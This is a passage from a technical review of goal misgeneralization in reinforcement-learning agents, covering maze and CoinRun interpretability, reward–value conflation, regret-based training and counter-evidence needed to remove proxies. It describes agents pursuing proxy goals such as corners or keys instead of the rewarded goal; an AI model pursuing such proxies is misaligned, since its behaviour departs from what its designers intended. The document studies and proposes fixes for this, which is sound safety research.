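where β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The larger β is, the more the agent earns simply for being in a promising position.

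In one example, an agent moves between three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward M. From the common state, the agent can try to move to the instrumental goal, but it succeeds with only a small probability ε. Once there, it can stay for any number of steps or move on to the terminal goal, which always leads back to the common state.

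With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting in the common state, and earns the agent 20 − 1 = 19. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of +1, a twentieth of the terminal goal's reward.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps making the circuit | 19/102 = 0.19 | 21/102 = 0.21 |
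| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | +1 |

Under the mistaken reward, staying at the instrumental goal gives almost five times as much reward as making the circuit. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore go there and stay, receiving a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible in this environment. The terminal goal still gives 20 times as much mistaken reward per visit, but another long wait follows each visit.

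With these values of M and ε, a degree of conflation just over 0.06 is enough to make the agent stay. If ε is much smaller, the threshold is close to 1/M, so a smaller error is enough to keep the agent from the true prize when that prize is larger. The paper's general theorem, which covers this same three-state environment, shows that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst outcome if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

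Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of the environment that make this happen. First, some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Second, other states have high value and allow frequent visits, but their true reward is well below average. In the example, the wait in the common state creates the first property, and the option to stay at the instrumental goal creates the second.

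The mistake can also enter a reward learned from people's choices. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A standard learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards along the two paths they are shown. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider where each path leads, so they add the value of its final state to the rewards along it.

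They then work out that, with unlimited data, the standard method would learn a reward equal to V* plus a constant if each choice were between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons linked all the states. The agent would therefore treat value entirely as reward. In the three-state example with ε = 1/100, it would stay at the instrumental goal whenever M is greater than about 1.01. With longer paths, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the failure.

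These are mathematical results about an idealised agent. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur in more realistic environments, but they leave a general theorem to future work and say that real learned rewards probably won't fit their definition exactly.

The agent in the three-state example also fails for a different reason from the one in Keys and Chests. It optimises its reward perfectly, but the reward is wrong. Udell's simple learner receives the right reward and picks up the means as a proxy while learning. Correcting the reward would fix the three-state agent if it then learned from the corrected version. In Keys and Chests, the reward was already correct, and the agent had never received any for collecting keys.

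Keys and Chests also lacks the second property, because the agent can pick up each key only once. A hoarding agent eventually runs out of keys to collect and can turn to the chests if it has time left. In the test example, this limited its loss to 37%. If the keys grew back, an agent that always preferred a key to a chest might never deliberately open a chest. A designer can impose a similar limit by rewarding each intermediate step only once per episode, as Crafter does. A learned attraction to keys has no such limit unless training includes mazes where the agent is better off leaving some keys behind.

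## What the trained networks contain

Saying that the agent in Keys and Chests internalised keys only describes its behaviour, which very different mechanisms could produce. The network might represent a key as a destination and work out a route to it, or it might consist of many separate habits that usually move the agent towards keys. Researchers have investigated this by comparing how well each description predicts an agent's movements, and by examining and altering the networks.

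### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization through a comparison that one of them, Laurent Orseau, had developed earlier with other colleagues. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one episode. We can explain τ by treating the policy as an agent, which pursues some reward function R, or as a device, which answers each observation by a fixed rule d. An observer doesn't know which R or d applies, so the definition averages over all the candidates:

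p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η_agt(R) is the prior weight on goal R, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The device terms are defined the same way. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new environment, it earns little reward and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

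Suppose a mouse takes a direct route of 20 steps to one corner of a maze with 400 squares. The agent explanation assumes only that the corner is the goal, which has a weight of 1/400. A device with a fixed move for each square could take the same route, but it would need the right move at all 20 squares. If there are four moves and every table of moves is equally likely, that has a weight of (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion. The agent explanation is then much more likely, unless a very short rule, such as "always go right", would also produce the route. The baseline in Armstrong and colleagues' coin experiment was a device of this kind. The result therefore depends on which devices the mixture includes and how much weight each one has.

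Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were the accessible squares, and the devices could detect only the kind of square directly ahead. In the table, a smaller number means the trajectory is more probable under the mixture.

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
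| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random unless it meets the old route | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

In the second row, the trajectory is about e^15.9, or eight million, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The definition sorts all four cases as intended, but the cases were easy. The experimenters scripted every trajectory, using shortest paths and random steps, so the check involved no trained network. They also say that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible weights for the goals are hard to choose.

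The test can't settle which of two goals an agent has if both predict the same movements. After observing τ, the weight of each goal becomes proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), so the relative weights of those two goals don't change. The mouse in the maze game starts at the bottom left, so "reach the top-right corner" and "get as far from the start as possible" will often fit equally well. The test also can't show how the network works. It would class a network that was really a lookup table as an agent if the entries all led to one place. Each candidate goal on the grid was a single square, so none described a policy drawn to two places at once.

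### A maze network drawn to both the cheese and the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found a policy of that kind. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, each with a different limit on where the cheese could be. Mini and colleagues focused on one trained on mazes with the cheese in the top-right five-by-five squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes a small image of the maze as input.

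They ran the network in 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and kept the 5,239 in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In these mazes, the cheese lay outside the training region, and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a "decision square". The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. This is a much stronger tendency to pursue cheese than the basic maze result suggests. The training mazes probably explain it, since a mouse that knows only the way to the corner will often miss cheese a few squares from the corner. The two networks whose training cheese stayed within the top-right one or two squares did not pursue cheese outside the corner region.

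Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the mouse's choice from the layout of the maze. Three distances were enough to predict it correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two points. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these distances grew. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without it, whereas dropping either of the others lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

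The straight-line distance to the cheese is the most informative of the three because the mouse has to walk around walls. An agent that cared only about collecting its reward soon would consider the number of steps to the cheese and ignore the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, as shard theory would predict. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two distances. When they repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, a higher step count and a greater distance from the corner reduced cheese-seeking in all of them, but straight-line distance to the cheese had no effect in three and a slight opposite effect in a fourth.

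To find what produced this behaviour, they looked at a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the picture. They picked out by eye 11 channels whose values were high wherever the cheese was, then replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence the mouse mostly through the position of the cheese, but they must also carry some other information, because the second figure is not zero.

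A broader version of this test gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The gap may be small because of the averaging, since at most squares the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction and the position of the cheese makes no difference.

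Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in channel 55, to a large positive value often made the mouse walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. Mini and colleagues measured this control by the average probability of each correct step towards a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move 1.3% and 2.6% of the time. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network must track cheese too. All the methods worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner, which suggests that the corner still attracted the mouse during the edits.

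They could also weaken the mouse's tendency to head for the cheese without choosing a new target for it. They recorded the layer's values in a maze with cheese, subtracted the values from the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the mouse ran made it much less likely to go to the cheese. In most mazes the effect was the same as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The subtraction thus seems to stop the network from detecting cheese at a particular place. If it instead weakened a general tendency to seek cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was. Adding the vector, which might be expected to strengthen that tendency, had no effect.

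The experimenters made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a copy whose path reached further into the top right. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, which is good evidence that the network handles the two attractions at least partly separately.

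*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) also examined a maze network. The network consistently moved towards the top right even when the maze contained no goal, so the attraction to the corner does not depend on seeing cheese.

The people who ran the main study were not neutral about the hypothesis. Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, supervised it. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023), the series of posts he published about the project as TurnTrout, lists Udell as a co-author of the main write-up and includes a post of predictions about the results. The results of the editing experiments are hard to attribute to wishful interpretation, since the mouse either goes to the edited square or doesn't. The researchers' expectations could more easily have influenced their choice of channels, which they made by eye, and their description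 of the results as "goals".

### Detectors in a CoinRun network

An agent that runs past a coin may still be able to detect it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained on the original version of CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level. They found detectors for coins, buzzsaws, enemies, boxes and left-facing walls in the third of its five convolutional layers, and traced how much each contributed to the critic's estimate of the agent's chance of finishing the level. At one point that estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the critic misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin.

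This makes it less likely that the agents ran past the coin because they could not detect it, although Hilton and colleagues studied a different network, trained for ten times as long. It also suggests that this critic used the coin, unlike the one that Langosco and colleagues tested, though one brief mistake is weak evidence. A critic that has learned to use both the wall and the coin would fit Udell's account of many proxies, in which the rewarded object is one of several useful features.

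Hilton and colleagues tested their interpretation by changing weights by hand to blind the agent to one hazard at a time. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed.

| Version | Lost to buzzsaws | Lost to enemies moving left | Lost to enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
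| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mostly removed the response to one hazard and left the responses to other hazards intact. (Enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise in the last column of the third row.) However, the first edit caused only about 39% as many extra failures as truly invisible buzzsaws did, so the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Both this response and the maze network's response to cheese depend on several overlapping detectors, and removing the obvious one weakens the response without eliminating it.

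In networks trained on only 100 levels, the critic seemed to have memorised how many steps remained until the end, and its features picked out irrelevant objects in the background. Two of the researchers judged 4% to 53% of the features in these networks interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% in networks trained on 100,000 levels. These scores are subjective, and the judges marked a feature down if it made the critic respond to something that shouldn't matter. A network may therefore have scored low partly because it had learned a proxy that made no sense to a human observer.

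### Looking for a goal that can be changed

If a network stored its goal in one place and used general skills to pursue it, an experimenter could insert a new goal and get competent behaviour towards it. In June 2025, a participant in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme reported an attempt to do this in Craftax, a survival game that, like Crafter, requires a long chain of steps. Such a game ought to favour an agent that keeps track of what it is currently trying to get. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained by PPO for a billion steps.

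The experimenter first trained linear predictors to predict the agent's next achievement, or the next item it would collect or make, from the network's internal activity. These predictors were accurate, but so were predictors that received only the agent's raw observation. The experimenter also tried to push the agent towards other goals using the directions learned from the network's activity, but this failed. These results are only weak evidence that the network represents no goals, because the observation in Craftax usually makes the sensible next step obvious, so the network's activity can add little to the prediction.

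Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter further trained copies of the agent, each on a single reward, such as one for killing cows or making torches, then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons, and when the experimenter transplanted the weights for two tasks together, the agent mostly pursued both.

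The experimenter concluded that the agent has goal-specific reflexes that can be partly redirected, and found no long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. However, the transplants do not show that the reflexes were already in those weights. The weights came from an agent that had received 50 million steps of reward for the new task, so a small change may have created the behaviour instead of activating an existing one. The original agent had already learned to do most of the tasks, so for those, the training more plausibly strengthened an old habit.

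*Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* describes a smaller experiment with a similar aim. The rewarded action alternated between picking up a blue key and picking up a purple one. Once the agent had learned the game, it could relearn either preference within 15 rounds of practice, fewer than it had needed for its first successes. The author guesses that the network has a separate component for the goal but had not found one. The agent could also have kept its general skills, such as avoiding the obstacle, while training rewrote its colour preference after each switch, since returns were low after a switch and then recovered with training.

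Reinforcement can produce planning. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024, 2025) and Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network developed a planning procedure that searches from both ends of the problem, although its training did not supply one. Sokoban offers no natural way to give the agent a different goal, so this work can't show whether the planner would work for another goal. It does show that if the Craftax agent doesn't plan, this isn't true of all networks trained by reward. An agent that doesn't look ahead does badly in Sokoban, but it can probably do well in Craftax by responding sensibly to what it sees.

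### Goals or reflexes

Mini and colleagues prefer to interpret the maze network as having several goals, with the situation determining which one it pursues. Another interpretation is that it has only a bundle of reflexes, such as "step towards visible cheese" and "otherwise step up or right", which are too simple to be called goals. Shard theory is partly compatible with both. In *Shard Theory*, Udell says that the smallest shards are rote sequences of behaviour that a particular input triggers, and that these are not well described as planners. Finding reflexes in a small network therefore doesn't count against his claim about proxies, which concerns what simple learners pick up.

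In the editing experiments, changing one number sent the mouse to a new square in an unfamiliar maze. A rote sequence of moves could not do this, so the network must combine the marked position with the layout of the walls. But it chooses only one step at a time, from the current picture. A rule that picks the corridor leading towards the marked square would explain the results without the network foreseeing its arrival or comparing the consequences of different routes. The evidence supports calling this behaviour "attraction", but not much more.

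*Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Bloom and Colognese, 2023) gives an example that a reflex clearly explains better than a represented goal does. The agents learned to avoid obstacles but also tried to avoid the goal square, apparently because the number for an obstacle in their input was three quarters of the number for the goal. An agent that represented the square as a goal would not have avoided it. The example also shows how a feature that never accompanied reward can come to steer an agent because of how the input happens to be encoded.

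The maze network gives only modest support to Udell's claim about the number of attractions. Mini and colleagues identified two, the corner and the cheese, and the cheese is the rewarded object itself. In some mazes the mouse went to neither, so there may be others, but the experiments were not designed to find dozens.

Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, agreed in a comment on Udell's post that certain learning algorithms tend to produce a mess of desires and aversions that needn't be consistent with each other, but he objected to calling them values. People have many desires, such as a craving for junk food, that they would remove if they could, and Byrnes thinks that a capable AI might likewise erase some of its desires to become more coherent. On this view, finding an attraction inside a network is little evidence of whether the attraction would survive once the system could reflect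 on it. A defender of the theory replied that "values" there means whatever tugs on thought and action from moment to moment, including an aversion to taking COVID tests after one had led to isolation, but conceded that such a broad definition has a drawback. The maze network's attraction to cheese is a value only in this broad sense.

Another commenter questioned how much behaviour reveals about the structure that produces it. Udell had argued that people avoid heroin because their existing shards steer them away from a drug predicted to strengthen a competing shard. The commenter pointed out that a single planner with a goal made up of thousands of proxies would also avoid heroin, because taking it would interfere with that goal. Such a planner could develop from shards that never negotiated, or from a network without distinct shards. The maze results are similarly ambiguous. Two separate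 attractions could each influence the mouse's next step, or the network could score the possible destinations and move the mouse toward the best one. Distances and the two vectors would affect the choice in either case.

A maze with two pieces of cheese might separate these possibilities. Suppose the corner lies to the right with a pull of 2, and two pieces of cheese lie down different branches to the left, each with a pull of 1.5. If every pull affects the next step, the pulls to the left add up to 3 and the mouse goes left with probability σ(3 − 2) = 73%. The episode ends at the first piece of cheese, so the second adds almost nothing to what the mouse can obtain. If the network instead compares single destinations, the mouse goes right with probability σ(2 − 1.5) = 62%.

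## How much counter-evidence in training removes a proxy

However a network represents its tendency to follow a proxy, further reward can correct that tendency only in situations where following the proxy lowers reward. Suppose a share α of training situations are like this, and an agent follows the proxy perfectly everywhere. In the worst case, it gets no reward in those situations and full reward in the rest, so it still gets 1 − α of the possible return, or 98% if α is 2%.

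The loss is often smaller than this. In the coin game, Armstrong and colleagues used a crude policy of moving right as a baseline, and it took a randomly placed coin in 55.50% of levels. If 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, that policy would miss 44.5% of those coins, or about 0.9% of all the coins in training.

The effect on the weights can be just as weak. In the linear agent that chose between the corner and the cheese, the corner contributed 3.2 and the cheese 0.8. When the two lie on the same side, the average update raises the corner's weight by 0.018. In conflicting mazes, where they lie on opposite sides, the average update lowers it by 0.076, so one conflicting maze cancels about four ordinary ones. The corner's weight therefore keeps rising when 2% of training mazes conflict, and falls only when more than 19% do.

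The cheese's weight rises in both kinds of maze because the reward is always at the cheese. Once the cheese contributes about 2, the corner's weight falls even if only 2% of training mazes are conflicting. Reaching that point takes roughly 2,000 average updates, compared with about 50 to learn the task. By then the agent goes to the corner in 97% of conflicting mazes, up from 92%. The correction is slow because the agent rarely takes the path to the cheese, and only the reward for taking it strengthens that choice.

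### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use two reward functions to describe the problem, the true goal R and a proxy goal R̃. Training uses only R. V^R(π; θ) is the expected discounted return of policy π in level θ under the true goal.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ)

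Training in such a level never discourages an agent that pursues the proxy optimally. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. If C is above zero, some levels fit neither definition, because pursuing the proxy there slightly reduces the return under the true goal, but never by more than C.

Suppose the cheese blocks the only route to the corner. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so the mouse can never reach the corner, and every policy is equally good at the proxy goal. At least one of these policies never touches the cheese, which is enough for the level to count as distinguishing, even though a mouse that walked towards the corner would reach the cheese and collect its reward.

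In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Why near-optimal training permits a proxy

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat any policy whose average return is within ε of the best as a possible result. They scale returns to between 0 and 1. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there.

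The proof constructs the policy. In each C-distinguishing level, the policy pursues the proxy in a way that loses more than C. In every other level, it pursues the proxy in any optimal way, which by definition loses nothing. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and the policy loses at most 1 in each, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the margin. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels.

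For example, with α = 2%, ε = 3%, C = 0.5 and β = 90%, a proxy-following policy loses at most 0.02 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment. Policies that pursue the cheese also lie within the margin, so the theorem shows that training could end with a proxy-following policy, but not how likely that is. Raising α above ε doesn't guarantee safety, because a proxy-following policy that loses only 0.1 in each distinguishing level stays within a 3% margin until such levels make up 30% of training.

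### Minimising the worst regret

The second theorem concerns a different training objective. The regret of a policy in a level is the return it could have earned minus the return it did earn:

G(π; θ) = max V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that ignores reachable cheese has high regret, but a mouse walled off from the cheese has none, because no policy could have done better. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest under the worst possible mix of levels for that policy. The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment.

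The proof relies on the policy being able to see which level it is in. One policy can therefore be optimal in every level, which makes its worst-case regret zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε under every mix of levels, including the mix in deployment. The proof assumes nothing about the proxy, so the designer doesn't have to know what the proxy is. The result holds for any change in the frequency of levels, but not for levels outside the space that training can draw on.

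If the method for finding the worst mix is off by up to η, the guaranteed margin grows to ε + η. The guarantee can also weaken when the agent can't see the whole level, because some regret is then unavoidable. Training may stop reducing regret in easier levels once that regret falls below the unavoidable regret in the hardest ones.

Training on the levels with the lowest return did not achieve the same thing when Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it. For most training mixtures, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes this method selected, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents rarely received any reward to learn from and did badly even in ordinary mazes.

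### Regret-based training in three mazes

Practical versions of minimax regret use an adversary, an algorithm that chooses the agent's training levels. One method, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It alternates between estimating the agent's regret on new levels and training the agent on stored ones, and it keeps the levels with the highest estimates in the store. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

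Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both methods with domain randomization, the standard practice of drawing levels from a fixed distribution. They used three environments: Cheese in the Corner, where the proxy is the top-left corner; Cheese on a Dish, where the cheese is on a dish in ordinary levels and away from it in distinguishing levels; and their version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

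| Environment | Share at which domain randomization worked | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | all worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | worked at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | depended on how they estimated regret |

A run of 200 million steps with domain randomization draws about 1.6 million mazes. When 1% of them had the cheese placed at random, the agent in Cheese in the Corner met about 16,000 such mazes and still learned to go to the corner. The agents were otherwise competent, since they did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish in the distinguishing ones.

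The regret-based methods helped by training the agent on a larger share of distinguishing levels. ACCEL, when given the exact regret of each level, performed well in all three environments at every share above zero. At the lowest share, the generator would supply only about 16 distinguishing mazes in a run of this length, so edited copies must have provided most of the counter-evidence. These methods took roughly twice as long to run because finding suitable levels requires extra play.

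The adversary can compute regret exactly only because a program can solve these small mazes. Otherwise it has to estimate the best possible return, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. In the earlier example with ten keys and three chests, the best return was 2.89 and the hoarding agent earned 1.81, a regret of 1.08. If the agent has never done better than 1.81 there, its estimated regret is zero and the level drops out of the store. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to reach a high score by luck. This may be why ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests.

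Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested trained policies in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Policies trained with more advanced methods or larger shares of distinguishing levels did badly at fewer positions, but some still did badly at certain positions.

The share needed also depends on how easily the network can detect the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, the experimenters gave the agent six identical grids showing the dish and one showing the cheese, to favour the dish. With one grid for each, domain randomization worked fairly well even at small shares, but adding more grids for the dish made it considerably less effective. A share that removes one proxy may therefore fail to remove another that is easier to detect.

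### Coins, cheese and the range of counterexamples

Langosco and colleagues had already tried placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of them greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past the coin, and larger shares reduced it further. They didn't try any share between 0 and 2%.

In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region at the upper right, which they enlarged from 1 square across to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better when tested with cheese anywhere in the maze, but they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the cheese was no longer always in the corner during training.

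A far larger share of the maze levels than of the coin levels contradicted the original proxy. If the cheese were equally likely to be on any square in a region five squares across, it would be away from the exact corner in 96% of mazes. But an agent could do well in all of them by going towards the upper right and then to any cheese nearby. No training maze contradicted that rule, so adding more mazes of the same kind would not have removed it. The maze network drawn to both the cheese and the corner was trained on such mazes, and its behaviour roughly fits this rule. The random coins could be anywhere the agent could reach, so it had no narrower region to rely on.

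Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar test in Cheese in the Corner, where they confined the cheese in distinguishing levels to a region around the corner. Domain randomization scored poorly on unrestricted mazes regardless of the region's size. The regret-based methods selected more of the restricted distinguishing levels, and in some cases this was enough for the agent to find cheese anywhere.

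The range of positions can't explain why 2% was enough in the coin game when Cheese in the Corner needed about 10%, since both used unrestricted positions. The difference may come from how easily an agent finds the reward by accident. An agent running right passes close to many coins, so one unusual jump can be enough to collect one. Reaching cheese on another branch of a maze may take several unusual moves in a row. If each needed move has a 5% chance, the agent will make a single one in 1 of 20 attempts but three in a row in only 1 of 8,000. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the games differ in many other ways.

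Training that leaves out the old proxy provides no counter-evidence. This may be why Brown and Young's agents kept their earlier preferences after training on a second object that lacked the proxy's features.

### From the corner to the cheese in stages

An agent that still follows a proxy may not have trained for long enough. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) tracked how agents shifted from the proxy to the rewarded goal during training. The experiments used a simplified Cheese in the Corner, an open 11-by-11 grid with the cheese placed at random in 40% to 70% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

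The agents usually passed through three stages. They first moved up or left with equal probability wherever they were. Later they took a shortest path to the corner, going through the cheese if it lay on such a path. Finally they went straight to the cheese. An agent stayed at one stage for a long time, then moved to the next quite suddenly. Some skipped the middle stage, especially when the cheese was often placed at random and the agent discounted later rewards only slightly. Even when 60% of episodes had randomly placed cheese, the agents typically spent a long time heading for the corner first.

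Elliott and colleagues explain this with singular learning theory, which describes how a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against complexity. Its measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient λ, is lower when a wider range of parameter settings gives almost the same performance. After n episodes, the idealised learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n

where G is the policy's average regret. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple policy with some regret can win at first and lose later. In 25 trained agents, their average estimates of λ were 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, as the theory predicts.

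This gives a rough answer to how much counter-evidence is enough. A corner-seeking policy has regret only when the cheese is elsewhere, so its average regret is αg, where α is the share of such episodes and g is the average loss in each. If the cheese-seeking policy has no regret and a coefficient higher by Δλ, the learner switches to it when

n / log n = Δλ / (αg)

The table assumes Δλ = 200, which is close to the measured difference between the last two stages, and a loss of g = 0.1, which is an invented value.

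| Share with the cheese elsewhere | Episodes before the switch | Distinguishing episodes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248,000 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 3.0 million | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 35 million | 35,000 |

The number of distinguishing episodes needed hardly changes as their share falls a hundredfold. In this idealised case, a designer could make up for a small share by training for longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found some support for this in Cheese on a Dish. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained by domain randomization gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. But if the number of distinguishing levels determines the result, a share ten times smaller would need more than 2 billion steps, so these runs were too short to test whether longer training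 can make up for it.

The formula describes a learner that weighs all policies against the data, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely gradient training matches it. A policy-gradient agent also has to try the better route before it can learn from it. This requirement limited how fast the linear agent learned, and its preference for the corner grew for a long time despite the conflicting mazes.

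### Adding information about the goal

Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid the need for rewards in levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy. Their agent recorded images from the first 50 steps of 50 levels with randomly placed coins. Their proprietary method then compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training to form two hypotheses about the goal. A person chose one hypothesis, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps.

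Another version received no human feedback and maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. It took the coin in 65.42% of levels, so keeping both hypotheses without feedback gave about half of the feedback agent's improvement over the standard agent.

The method works only if one of the candidates is the intended goal. One yes-or-no answer can decide between two candidates, but choosing among the forty-four correlates in the delivery example would take at least six answers. If Udell is right that complex tasks produce many proxies, listing the candidates could be harder than choosing between them. The algorithm was set up to produce exactly two hypotheses, and the game it was tested on has two well-known ones. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't check how much this affected the result.

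*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) used feedback from GPT-4 Turbo to train agents in the maze, with the cheese in an upper-right region up to 10 squares across. After two thirds of the 75 million training steps, the researchers showed GPT-4 Turbo samples of the agent's behaviour and asked how the agent's training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location.

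They then recorded 158 episodes with the cheese placed anywhere and formed 1,800 pairs from them. The language model judged which episode in each pair was better. It chose the episode shown second 56% of the time, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it instead of the original reward for the rest of training, which used the original mazes.

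The resulting agents earned more reward in unrestricted mazes than ordinary agents for seven of the ten region sizes, with the largest gain when the region was four squares across. For the other three sizes, they did about as well. All kept their full training reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory think the reward model penalised going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

The method gave no improvement when the cheese was always in the corner. The reward model had learned from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but the agent never trained in one, so going to the corner and going to the cheese still earned the same reward. A better reward function therefore does not help if the agent never meets a situation where the proxy and the goal earn different rewards.

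### Producing the situations and rewarding them correctly

Regret-based training also fails when none of the available levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal, because the adversary has nothing to select. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that ACCEL prevented this failure when its edits could move the cheese anywhere, even though the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. The designer still had to supply an editor that could separate the cheese from the corner. For cases where no distinguishing level is accessible before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues, in which an agent detects unfamiliar situations and accepts a penalty to ask an expert what to do.

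Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels, and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. For the delivery robot, the designer would have to simulate lit houses with nobody home and withhold the reward there. If the reward program itself used the lights to determine whether somebody was home, it would reward deliveries to those houses. An agent that followed the lights would then have no regret in those levels, so the adversary would have no basis for selecting them.

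## When a learner tracks the reward signal itself

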